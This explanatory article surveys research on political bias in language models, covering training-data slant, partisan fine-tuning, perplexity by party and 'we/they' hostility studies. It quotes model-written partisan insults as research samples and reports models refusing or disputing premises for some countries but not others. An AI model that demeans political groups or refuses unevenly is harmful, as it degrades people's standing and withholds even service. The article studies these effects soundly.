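# Political bias in large language models and harm without intent

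## What is political bias in a language model, and what counts as harm without intent?

Political bias in a language model is a tendency to favour or disparage one political side, or to serve people differently because of their politics. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes by predicting what text comes next. Developers train these models on large collections of human writing, including writing in which people attack their political opponents. The question is whether a model can reproduce that hostility and do harm when no user has asked for it and no developer has planned it.

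Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, acknowledged in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) that there is no agreed definition of political bias and no consensus on how to measure it. "Harm" and "intent" are hardly better defined.

### Learning by prediction

To train a language model, software first splits each document into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. This process is repeated an enormous number of times.

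Suppose a forum post in the training data reads "People who vote for them are idiots." If the model gave "idiots" a probability of 0.2, the penalty is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.8, it would be about 0.2. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly the units of its network act on one another, to reduce the penalty. This makes the model more likely to end similar sentences with "idiots."

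A trained model writes by making the same predictions, but with no document to check them against. Software picks one of the more likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

The penalty does not depend on whether a sentence is true or fair. Savcisens (2025), in the short commentary *Large language models act as if they are part of a group*, infers from this that models are likely to absorb the prejudices in their training text. The inference is reasonable, though "absorb" could mean either that a model becomes able to produce prejudiced text or that it produces such text when nobody asked. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model trained on enough Romantic poetry, which can both recognise a new poem in that style and produce one. Partisan abuse is also a style, so a model could learn to produce it in the same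 way.

### Where politics can get in

Developers train a language model in stages. The Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 family of models, which gives an idea of the stages' relative sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage, pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including text crawled from the web and a large set of academic papers. The model then trains on 100 billion tokens selected to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and on another 50 or 100 billion to learn to handle long documents. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and has no particular habit of answering questions.

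Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers show it example requests with good answers, then pairs of answers with the better one marked, and then have it write its own answers and reward those that score well. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used 45 billion tokens, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), so pretraining used roughly 130 times as much text. That ratio is a poor measure of influence, because post-training comes last and works directly on the behaviour users see. The stages also overlap somewhat, since the Olmo team deliberately put some instruction data into the later part of base training.

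Political content can enter at each of these points. In pretraining it comes from the documents, and developers influence it mainly by choosing what to collect and filter out. In post-training it comes from the people or programs that write the examples, rank the answers and set the rewards. Anthropic, for instance, rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of character traits, including answering in a way that should not let a reader identify it as conservative or liberal. Aiming for neutrality in this way is also a deliberate political choice.

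The system prompt, which comes next, is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot's operator places before every conversation. In *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Anthropic describes using it to give Claude explicit instructions on political neutrality in every conversation on its own site. Businesses that build products on Claude can write different instructions.

Bias can also enter after pretraining. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the Office of Management and Budget to US federal agencies, lists what an agency may ask about before it buys a model. The list includes training, system prompts, content filters and any changes by a reseller, such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of text. The user's message and any web pages the chatbot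 retrieves can also affect its answer. A hostile sentence in that answer is therefore not enough to show whether the cause was pretraining or one of these other sources.

### Three things called political bias

People use the phrase for at least three things, which can occur separately.

- **Slant on issues.** A user asks whether a city should raise its minimum wage. The answer sets out four developed arguments in favour and one limp sentence against. It insults nobody.
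- **Hostility toward a party or its supporters.** A user asks for a summary of turnout figures in a county election, and the answer refers in passing to one party's voters as "sheep".
- **Unequal treatment of people because of their politics.** Two applicants send in the same CV, except that one volunteered for the Democrats and the other for the Republicans. A model that screens the applications scores one of them lower, in perfectly polite language.

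A model could be hostile without showing any slant on a left-right scale, for example if it insulted both parties' voters equally. It could also lean heavily to one side on taxes and immigration while describing everyone politely. Evidence for one of the three is therefore weak evidence for the others, and a study's title rarely makes clear which one was measured.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) compares models' predictions of parliamentary votes with the real record, and reports a model's ideological tendency separately from its bias toward named political entities. The natural way to test for unequal treatment is to hold the case fixed and change only whom it concerns. *Poli-Bias* (2026) does this for countries in international conflicts, using 5,600 pairs of prompts and seven open-weight models. Every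 model treated countries in tension or open conflict less evenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Part of the gap came from models refusing to answer or disputing the premise for one country but not the other, which a test that looked only for rude words would have missed.

Company definitions cut the matter differently. In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) there are five headings:

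- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- declining political questions without good reason

Most of these concern slant or the treatment of the person typing. None is specifically about contempt for a group absent from the conversation. Such contempt could still lower the score under the headings for opinion or amplification, but a good overall score does not measure it directly.

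### Disliking opponents as people

Political scientists already distinguish between slant and hostility in people. Ideological polarization is the distance between two parties' policy positions, while affective polarization is the dislike and distrust that partisans feel toward the other side. Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues (2019) argue in *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* that the two are distinct, and that dislike can grow while the policy gap shrinks.

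Researchers usually measure partisan feeling with a "feeling thermometer", on which survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The gap is the rating of a respondent's own party minus the rating of the opposing party. In the American National Election Study, the average gap rose from 22.64 degrees in 1978 to 40.87 in 2016, mainly because people felt colder toward the opposing party.

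The feeling also affects decisions unrelated to policy. In one experiment that Iyengar and colleagues review, participants chose which of two high-school students should receive a scholarship. About 79 per cent of Democrats and 80 per cent of Republicans picked the applicant from their own party. Even when the applicant from the other party had clearly better grades, participants chose that applicant no more than 30 per cent of the time.

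Social psychologists trace this to a habit of sorting people into "us" and "them", which appears even when the groups are based on something as trivial as which painter people prefer. Ingroup solidarity is favourable language or treatment towards "us", and outgroup hostility is negative language or treatment towards "them". In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) applied both terms to language models by measuring the tone of sentences beginning "We are" and "They are".

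Two findings about people are reasons to classify political text carefully. Druckman and Levendusky found that respondents who rate "the other party" have politicians in mind more than voters, and that they express more animus when the question is about politicians. Bankert and Zingher (2026) find that strong partisanship and hostility to the other party do not always go together, whichever of several measures they use. So an angry post about a senator is not quite an attack on the senator's voters, and a loyal campaign speech may contain no hostility. Counting the partisan documents in a training collection would therefore overstate the number of hostile ones.

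### Whose intent?

Hostile intent could come from the user, the developer, or possibly the model itself. A user may ask for hostile text, such as a post mocking the other party's voters. A developer may build hostility in through the choice of training examples or the wording of a system prompt (an operator who writes the system prompt counts as a developer here). "Without explicit intent" here means that neither the user nor the developer intends hostility. This definition does not depend on whether a model can intend anything, or be hostile in any sense beyond its output.

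In the study by Hu and colleagues, for example, a model called OPT-IML-30B completed a sentence beginning "They are" with "just a bunch of dumb" followed by an obscenity. The researchers had not asked for an insult, and it is hard to imagine that the developers wanted one. The sentence names no group, political or otherwise, so by itself it is not evidence of political hostility.

Some cases are hard to classify as harm without intent. OpenAI's test set includes a question about why conservatives "weaponize" family values. Someone who types that has not requested abuse but has given the model a hostile frame to continue, so an abusive reply would be a poor example of uninvited harm. A company may also know that its training text contains abuse and use it anyway. That shows foresight and perhaps carelessness, but not intent, and it leaves open whether the company is responsible.

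American federal policy already makes a similar distinction. Under President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which governs what AI models federal agencies may buy, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. Read alone, that clause does not cover hostility that came accidentally from the training text. But the sentence before it requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan and omits the word "intentionally", so an agency could perhaps use it to object to accidental bias.

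### What counts as harm

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning distinguish two main categories of harm, which *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) traces to 2017 work by Barocas and colleagues. Allocative harm (sometimes "allocational") is the unfair loss of a resource, opportunity or service, such as a loan or a job interview. Representational harm concerns how a system depicts a group and how that depiction affects the group's standing. The clearest example is demeaning content, which *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) defines as content that mocks or degrades particular groups or diminishes their dignity.

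Researchers developed these categories mostly with race and gender in mind, and the categories fit political parties imperfectly. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) defines representational harm as any negative, stereotyped or unfair depiction of someone on the basis of identity. Calling a party's voters "sheep" meets this definition if party membership is an identity, and Iyengar and colleagues argue that it is a strong one. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* ties representational harm to the subordination of a social group. The same insult may not count under that definition, because the supporters of a large party that regularly wins elections are not obviously subordinate.

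Researchers also disagree over whether the words are the harm or the cause of it. Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, borrow the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between the act a speaker performs in saying something and the effect it has on the world. They treat the system's output as the act and the harm as the effect. This standard is more demanding and better for the present question, because it requires evidence of how the output affects readers, not just evidence that models write demeaning sentences.

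Allocative harm has become a more realistic concern for language models because they now act as agents with limited human oversight. The 2023 paper notes that language systems are not typically used to hand out opportunities, but a model that ranks job applicants does so. Direct evidence of this harm is still scarce. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* observes that researchers rarely measure real-world disparities and usually test whether a model performs equally well for different groups. Unequal performance is a warning sign, but it does not show that anyone lost something as a result.

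A third kind of harm falls on readers, whose opinions or feelings about other people may shift after they read a slanted or hostile answer. This overlaps with representational harm, since a group loses standing partly because readers come to think less of it. It merits a separate category because it affects the reader rather than the group described, and because researchers can test it directly by measuring readers' attitudes before and after they read an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies influence and manipulation as malicious use, where someone intends to persuade, so unplanned persuasion fits poorly in that category.

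### The chain from text to harm

The claim that hostility in training text does harm without anyone intending it is a chain of four links:

1. **Hostile text.** The training collection contains a meaningful amount of hostility toward political groups.
2. **What the model learns.** Training on that text changes the model in a way that goes beyond an ability to recognise hostility.
3. **What the model writes.** The change appears in the output of models that people use, after post-training and under a system prompt, when no user has asked for it.
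4. **Who is harmed.** The output demeans a group with some effect on its standing, worsens a decision or a service, or alters what readers think and feel.

The claim fails if any link in the chain fails. Developers might filter out most of the abuse. A model might learn to predict insults without any tendency to produce them unprompted. Post-training might suppress the tendency, or readers might not be bothered. Even if each of the four links had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have only about a 41 per cent chance.

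A model could be politically biased even if the hostility in its pretraining text never affected its output. The people who rank answers in post-training could introduce a slant of their own, and so could an operator with a badly worded system prompt. Either might do real harm by accident.

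## How much political slant is in the training text, and does it carry over?

Researchers can count the political documents in a model's training data only if the developer releases the data, and most developers do not. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every training stage of OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models, from web crawl to finished assistant. Ceron and colleagues (2025) classified this kind of data by political leaning and found that most of it leaned left, according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026).

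### Political documents in an open collection

The team drew random samples from four OLMo 2 datasets. Dolma is used for pretraining, and Dolmino, a more strictly filtered collection, is used for the last part of base training. The other two are used for post-training, and one contains example answers while the other contains ranked answers. A classifier labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in all four datasets, and political documents were far more common in the pretraining data than in the post-training data.

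Much of the left-leaning text came from large news outlets, above all The Guardian and HuffPost. The right-leaning text in Dolma came more from online communities and younger sites, such as FreeRepublic and Townhall, than from established outlets such as National Review and The Telegraph. In Dolmino, it was almost all blog posts. The researchers judged the right-wing sources more extreme on the whole, so the right-leaning side could contribute more than its share of abuse despite having fewer documents. The labels cannot show whether it did, because they record a document's slant but do not measure hostility.

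Religion and reproductive rights were prominent topics in the pretraining data, while the post-training data contained more about gender equality, inclusive education and restrictions on hate speech. Developers write much of the post-training data to make a chatbot helpful and harmless, so someone who writes examples to stop it from insulting people may take a side on a contested policy without meaning to.

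To compare the data with the models, the team chose eight policy issues, such as a larger welfare state and tighter limits on migration. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, marked which documents supported or opposed each policy. The score of a dataset on an issue is

(S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. With 300 documents in favour and 100 against, the score is 200/400, or 0.5. The team derived the models' stances on the same issues from their answers to policy questions.

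The two sets of scores matched closely, with an average correlation of 0.90 (1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.88 between Dolma and the 13-billion-parameter base model, and 0.93 between the ranked answers and the model trained on them. The base model's answers mostly favored the same sides as the finished chatbot's, but more weakly. The researchers inferred from this that pretraining probably encodes the slant.

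They also acknowledged that correlation does not establish cause. All the OLMo 2 models were trained on much the same collection, so they could not see how the models would have answered if it had leaned right. Wide public support for environmental protection, for example, could influence the documents and, by some other route, the chatbot's answers. The stances in the four datasets are also similar, so it is hard to tell which stage shaped the finished chatbot. The base model and the pretraining documents did not match on foreign policy, where the model favoured an open policy although the documents took no clear side.

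The correlations are also imprecise because each rests on only eight issues. By the usual formula, a value of 0.88 is compatible with a true value between about 0.46 and 0.98, so the rise to 0.93 is not evidence that post-training strengthened the slant. The program that marked the documents also made many errors. Its macro-F1, an accuracy score where 100 is perfect, averaged 65 and was 53 on law and order.

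Other models are harder still to check. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) compares eight models with training collections on issues from US Supreme Court cases, but only two were trained on the exact collection they were compared with. For the rest, the researchers had to use the closest public substitute.

### Changing the text on purpose

A better test is to change the training text and see whether the model changes with it. *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (Feng, Park and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to use this approach to test both whether partisan text shifts a model's political positions and whether that shift changes its performance on a task that affects people.

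The researchers started with two small models from 2019, RoBERTa and GPT-2, and continued pretraining separate copies of each on six collections of text. Three collections came from news outlets, one each for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources. The other three had the same split but came from the discussion site Reddit, with non-political forums as the centre. Each version then took the Political Compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that scores people from −10 to 10 on an economic axis and a social axis. RoBERTa fills in blanks and does not write replies, so the researchers gave it a sentence of the form "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose".

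The models generally moved in the direction of the text. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa on the social axis from 2.97 (conservative) to −3.03 (liberal). Most shifts were much smaller. On the same axis, news text moved RoBERTa by an average of 0.64 points and Reddit text by 1.60. Training for longer or on more partisan text did not push RoBERTa to the extremes.

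The researchers next trained four partisan versions of RoBERTa to detect hate speech, using the same examples for each. Overall accuracy hardly differed, but the versions differed in how well they detected hate speech against particular groups. On hate speech against Black people, the version trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the version trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0. On hate speech against white people, the right-leaning version scored higher, 86.9 to 86.2. The pattern had exceptions. For example, the right-leaning Reddit version was the worst of the four at detecting hate speech against men. In a separate test on misinformation, the left-leaning versions were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with left-leaning ones, and the right-leaning versions did the opposite.

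Differences of a point or two are small, though they would add up on a platform that screens millions of posts. The result matters here because Feng and colleagues had filtered potentially hateful content out of the partisan text. Training on fairly civil text was enough to make a detector treat groups unequally, without any instruction to do so. Because of the filter, the experiment cannot show whether partisan text leads to outgroup hostility, but later experiments with partisan fine-tuning examined that question.

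Training models on partisan text last, with no other text mixed in, also exaggerates how much influence that text would normally have. In ordinary pretraining, it is mixed with many other kinds of text. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 models that differed only in the recipe for their pretraining data. It measured stereotypes about groups such as races, genders and religions, but did not test party politics.

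Changing the mix of training text had modest and rather erratic effects. On one benchmark, a score of 50 per cent means that a model favours stereotyped sentences no more often than their opposites. A model trained on the Dolma collection alone scored 60.97, and one trained on a different web collection alone scored 61.92. A mixture with three quarters of the web collection scored 63.49, higher than either. Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to balance, but it moved the race scores up on one benchmark and down on another. If political slant behaves in the same way, balancing left-leaning and right-leaning documents might not produce a balanced model.

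### How surprising is each party's language?

Questionnaires work badly on base models, which often fail to answer them. Lerner and Yvon avoid the problem by measuring how well a model predicts what politicians have actually written or said. Their main measure is perplexity, which is higher when a text surprises the model more:

PPL(t) = 2^(−(1/L) · log₂ P(t))

Here t is the text, L is its length in tokens, and P(t) is the probability the model gives to the text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The exponent is the pretraining penalty averaged over the tokens, measured in bits.

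Suppose a model gives the four tokens in one party's sentence probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, or 2⁻⁸, so the sentence takes 8 bits, an average of 2 bits per token. Its perplexity is 2² = 4, which means the model's average uncertainty was the same as for a choice among four equally likely tokens. If each token in another party's sentence is half as probable as its counterpart in the first, the average rises to 3 bits and the perplexity to 8.

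Lerner and Yvon tested ten models, consisting of five base models and their instruction-tuned versions, on party manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages. For the manifestos they used a related measure, bits per character, and matched the parties' texts by length, because length affects the score. They then ranked five families of parties in each of ten languages. The easiest family to predict got 4 points and the hardest got 0, so a model that treated them equally would give each an average of 2.0. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, were:

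| Party family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---:|---:|
| Socialist and other left | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Social democratic | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Liberal | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Conservative | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Nationalist and radical right | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Social-democratic manifestos were usually the easiest to predict and nationalist ones almost always the hardest. Conservative manifestos were easier to predict than liberal ones, so the ranking does not follow the left-right order. The pattern was different in the European Parliament, where the base version of the same model had a perplexity of 17.7 for the main centre-left group, 17.8 for the main centre-right group and 17.9 for Europe of Freedom and Democracy, a Eurosceptic group on the right. Members outside any group were harder to predict, at 21.7, but so were the Greens, at 21.0.

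High perplexity on nationalists' speeches does not show that a model is biased against nationalists. A party's speeches may be hard to predict because they use unusual words, are rare in the training data or are more improvised. A model trained on no Finnish would have high perplexity on a Finnish tax code, which would not be evidence of prejudice. Low perplexity does not rule out bias either, because a model could predict a party's slogans perfectly and still write insults about its voters. To test for contempt, researchers would have to compare the probabilities the model assigns to hostile and neutral sentences *about* a party, rather than measure its perplexity on the party's own words.

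High perplexity can still do a party some harm. Lerner and Yvon found that the groups whose speeches a model predicts badly also tend to get worse translations from it, which would be unequal treatment even without any hostility.

The same study also compared models before and after instruction tuning. Across the groups in the European Parliament, the two versions' perplexities had a correlation of .99 for the Llama and Qwen models and .97 for Gemma. Lerner and Yvon infer that unequal treatment of parties stems from pretraining. This evidence is convincing for the predictability of text, but much weaker for the opinions a chatbot expresses. Instruction tuning teaches a model how to respond to requests and leaves most of its knowledge of language in place, so the ranking of parties by perplexity could stay the same even if every political answer changed.

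### Does the slant come from pretraining or post-training?

Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots, ten times each, and most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. Five base models scored close to the centre, so in this first comparison the slant seemed to come from post-training.

But random answers also score close to the centre, and the base models' results were mostly indistinguishable from random ones. About 42 per cent of the base models' replies were invalid, compared with 11 per cent for the chatbots. Rozado checked a sample of the software's interpretations of the base models' replies and agreed with only 56 per cent of them. He called this part of the study inconclusive and pointed out that a slant from pretraining might become visible only once fine-tuning had taught the model to answer coherently,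 even if the fine-tuning was politically neutral.

Rozado also fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on about seven million tokens of left-leaning text and another on a similar amount of right-leaning text. Each copy shifted toward the politics of its training text. This shows that a small amount of later training can give a chatbot a slant, but not that commercial chatbots got theirs that way.

A year later, Rozado used different methods and got a different result for base models. In *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), he had models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures. He then measured how much the text used phrases typical of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, which way the recommendations leaned, and how positive the comments were about politicians on each side. All three measures showed a mild left lean in the base models and a stronger one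 in the chatbots. Only the orientation tests still put the base models at the centre. Their apparent neutrality in 2024 was therefore probably due, at least in part, to the use of questionnaires.

Researchers can also get a base model to answer by putting a few sample questions and answers in the prompt. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) applies this to Llama and OLMo base models, which gave no usable "yes" or "no" without the samples. When the samples were included, instruction tuning had a small or moderate effect on most questions but reversed the slant on a few, including one on stay-at-home parenting. This method lets researchers compare a model before and after instruction tuning, but the samples may steer the answers.

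Some researchers think surveys of base models are hopeless. Lerner and Yvon cite Labat and colleagues (2026), who found that the answers varied too much with the phrasing of the prompt to reveal any bias. The problem is milder in chatbots. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rewording the Political Compass statements changed the size of the differences between languages, and sometimes their direction. A survey can perhaps establish that a chatbot leans left, but it is poorly suited to measuring a small change between a base model and its chatbot.

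The best evidence for post-training as a source of slant comes from international politics. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven base models with their chat versions. In one scenario, a country shoots down another's military aircraft, and the model must choose which country acted more justifiably. The researchers also asked which acted less justifiably and swapped the order of the countries, to cancel out any tendency to choose the first answer. They measured the probabilities of the answer options "A" and "B" directly, so a base model did not have to write a coherent reply.

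Six of the seven base models were nearly neutral towards China. The base version of Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, gave China roughly even odds against other countries, while the chat version favoured China by about 18 to 1. In six of the seven families, post-training shifted the model in the direction associated with its developer's country or region, though with only seven families this could be chance (p = 0.125). Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may hold a latent bias that a forced choice does not reveal, but the change in Qwen is too large to dismiss. A perplexity measure could easily have missed it.

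The experiment compares stages of training and does not isolate the effect of the people who rated answers, although the paper's title attributes the slant to "the humans". *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) examines reward models, the programs that score a chatbot's answers during post-training. Several open-source reward models gave higher scores to left-leaning statements than to right-leaning counterparts. According to Communications of the ACM, the researchers suspected that the human ratings were the cause. They trained new reward models on factual material with explicit political content removed, and these still favoured the left-leaning statements. Since developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models, some of the slant that enters in post-training may have come originally from pretraining.

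Someone other than the developer can also slant pretraining text on purpose, which can bias a model without the developer intending it. Waight, Yang and colleagues argue in *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that governments that control their countries' media influence American chatbots through the training data, and that this partly explains why chatbots can answer the same political question differently in different languages.

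Researchers can separate the effects of pretraining and post-training by giving different base models the same post-training and the same base model different post-training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) does this by swapping instruction data between models from the OLMo and T5 families. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. These were cognitive biases, or systematic errors of judgement like those found in people, not political ones. Yahia and colleagues found something similar for social stereotypes, which formed mostly in the first 7 per cent of a small OLMo 2 model's pretraining and changed little overall afterwards.

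Political slant may be easier to change than obscure errors of judgement, because developers have more reason to work on it directly in post-training. Anthropic, for example, rewards Claude for not sounding liberal or conservative. Repeating the exchange between OLMo and T5 with base models trained on left-leaning and right-leaning collections would show how much of the slant survives post-training.

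## Do models reproduce hostility between political groups?

Hu and colleagues tested whether language models describe "them" more negatively than "us", whether partisan text widens the gap, and whether the gap appears in people's real conversations with chatbots. The experiments on political slant did not test whether partisan text makes a model hostile. Hu and colleagues' 2023 preprint covered 56 models. The figures here come from the December 2024 version in *Nature Computational Science*, which covers 77.

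### Finishing the sentence

In the basic test, the researchers gave a model the words "We are" or "They are" and let it continue for up to 50 tokens. They threw out very short sentences and near-repeats, which removed 40 to 70 per cent of the output, and carried on until they had at least 1,000 sentences for each prompt from each model.

Hu and colleagues had to prompt chatbots differently, because GPT-4 typically responded to the opening words alone by saying that the message seemed to have been cut off. When they asked chatbots to finish the sentence, they got many near-copies of "We are ready to tackle any challenge that comes our way." They then put a random sentence from a collection of web text before the request, which made the answers more varied.

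A separate program then labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. It was a version of RoBERTa that its developers had trained on tweets to recognise sentiment. For each language model, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, which relates the odds of an outcome to several factors at once:

ln(odds that a sentence is negative) = α + β₁·They + β₂·Variety + β₃·Length

Here "They" is 1 for a "They are" sentence and 0 for a "We are" sentence. Variety is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and Length is the number of tokens. Including both reduces the risk of mistaking a difference in writing quality for a difference in attitude. The odds ratio is e raised to the power β₁. If it is reliably above 1, Hu and colleagues say the model shows outgroup hostility. A matching equation for positive sentences, with "we" and "they" reversed, measures ingroup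 solidarity.

The researchers tested 56 models with the bare prompt. Of these, 50 showed outgroup hostility and 52 showed ingroup solidarity. Across all 56, the odds of a negative sentence were 115 per cent higher after "They are" than after "We are", and the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are".

People write this way too. The researchers took human sentences with the same openings from four web collections that developers commonly use for pretraining. The odds of a sentence being negative were 70 per cent higher for "they" than for "we", and the odds of it being positive were 68 per cent higher for "we" than for "they", so the pattern was already in the kind of text the models learned from. In 42 models, outgroup hostility did not differ significantly from the human average, although a test on 2,000 sentences could miss a moderate difference.

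### From odds to rates

Odds ratios are easy to misread. An increase of 115 per cent in the odds does not mean 115 per cent more negative sentences.

If 20 per cent of a model's "we" sentences are negative, the odds of a negative sentence are 20 to 80, or 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.15 raises the odds for "they" sentences to about 0.54. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the rate, so about 35 per cent of the "they" sentences would be negative (0.54/1.54). With an odds ratio of 6.5, which Hu and colleagues found after training on partisan tweets, the rate would be about 62 per cent (1.625/2.625). The paper describes that result as "550% more likely", which would mean an impossible 130 per cent if it referred to the rate.

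The table applies the same assumption to the study's main results.

| Source of the sentences | Odds ratio for negative "they" sentences | Negative "they" sentences if 20% of "we" sentences are negative |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human-written web text | 1.70 | 30% |
| 56 models given the bare prompt | 2.15 | 35% |
| Small models before training on partisan tweets | 1.83 | 31% |
| The same models afterwards | 6.50 | 62% |
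| Models in real chats | 1.57 | 28% |
| Users in real chats | 2.58 | 39% |

The 20 per cent is only an illustration. If just 2 per cent of "we" sentences were negative, an odds ratio of 2.15 would imply that about 4 per cent of "they" sentences were negative. A model could therefore count as hostile in this study while rarely describing "them" negatively.

### Training on partisan tweets

The second experiment is the most important for understanding how training text affects output, because the researchers changed the text themselves. They fine-tuned all twelve models in the GPT-2, BLOOM and BLOOMZ families on posts by US Republicans or Democrats, then repeated the sentence test.

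Before fine-tuning on partisan posts, the odds of a negative sentence were 83 per cent higher for "they" than for "we", and afterwards 550 per cent higher. The odds of a positive sentence were 86 per cent higher for "we" than for "they" before fine-tuning and 361 per cent higher afterwards. Some of the new sentences named political opponents even though the prompt didn't mention politics. The smallest GPT-2 model wrote "They are the evil Democrats who have failed America" after training on Republican posts, and "They are just as despicable as Trump supporters" after training on Democratic ones.

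Hu and colleagues describe the models as "roughly five times more hostile" after fine-tuning. This seems too strong, because the odds ratio rose by a factor of about three and a half, and the share of negative "they" sentences doubled in the worked example.

They also tried to find out which part of the tweets was responsible. They fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on seven versions of the data, removing half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both. Removing half of either kind made little difference. Removing all of one kind helped more, and removing all of both brought the two biases back to about their original level or below it. The increase therefore depended on those particular sentences, and was not simply an effect of training on short, informal posts. (Filtering as a remedy raises other problems, which come later.)

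This is good causal evidence that partisan text can make a model write more negatively about "them", but much weaker evidence of how much ordinary pretraining does this. The twelve models are now old, and the largest had only 3 billion parameters. The tweets were the last text the models were trained on and were not mixed with other text, as with the partisan text in the experiment by Feng and colleagues. The models also had no post-training afterwards to make them polite.

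Post-training seems to reduce the gap. Hu and colleagues found less outgroup hostility in instruction-tuned models than in the matching base models, although ingroup solidarity did not fall significantly. Models that had also learned from ratings of their answers scored lower on both. But the researchers gave the post-trained models a longer prompt that included a random sentence from the web, while the base models got a shorter prompt without one. Among the few models that could handle both prompts, the longer one reduced outgroup hostility in some and increased it in another. Some of the apparent benefit of post-training could therefore come from the prompt.

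*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (2026) found similar asymmetries in Chinese. Instruction tuning often narrowed the gap in sentiment, but the gap in toxicity, or abusive language, was more persistent. A chatbot that sounds friendlier on average may therefore still be more abusive about "them" than about "us".

### Real conversations

For the third part of the study, Hu and colleagues searched two public collections of chats, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They found 25,395, most written by models. The odds of being negative were higher for "They are" sentences than for "We are" sentences, by 57 per cent in the models' text and 158 per cent in the users' text. By this measure, users were more hostile towards "them" than the models were, and about equally warm towards "us".

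The pattern is not just a product of an odd laboratory prompt, but the researchers did not separate text that users requested from text that models wrote unasked. A user might ask for a villain's speech, or paste in an angry letter and ask the chatbot to correct its grammar. Either request could produce a negative "they" sentence that the user wanted. The result is therefore poor evidence of harm without intent, even if some of the sentences did demean a real group.

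*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that comments written with a model's help are less hostile, even as their political positions move apart. One of its measures compares the average meaning of a comment's words with the meaning of the word "hate". This is rough because a sober comment about hate crime might score as hostile.

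### Is a negative "they" sentence hostile?

The step from negative sentiment to hostility is the weakest part of the argument. One sentence that the classifier labelled negative was an apology from a BLOOM model, which began "We are also sorry for all the inconvenience". A sympathetic sentence such as "They are still waiting for clean water" could also count as negative. In English, "they" need not even refer to people, as in a shoe review that says "They are cheap and fall apart in a week".

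"We are" and "They are" also tend to introduce different kinds of text. Businesses and clubs often describe themselves with "We are", and rarely in negative terms. Hu and colleagues found that models wrote about different topics after the two openings. The results were largely the same when they controlled for topic, so this difference is probably not the whole explanation. Still, a broad topic label would not distinguish an advertisement from a complaint about the same product.

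The preprint also describes a small test in which the researchers gave the smallest GPT-2 model prompts of the form "As Republicans, we are" and "As Republicans, they are", and did the same for Democrats and some non-political groups. The odds ratios were similar to those for prompts without a named group. Both prompts in each pair describe the same group, so the result suggests that the model was warmer when a group was speaking about itself. It does not show that a Republican "we" led to worse descriptions of Democrats.

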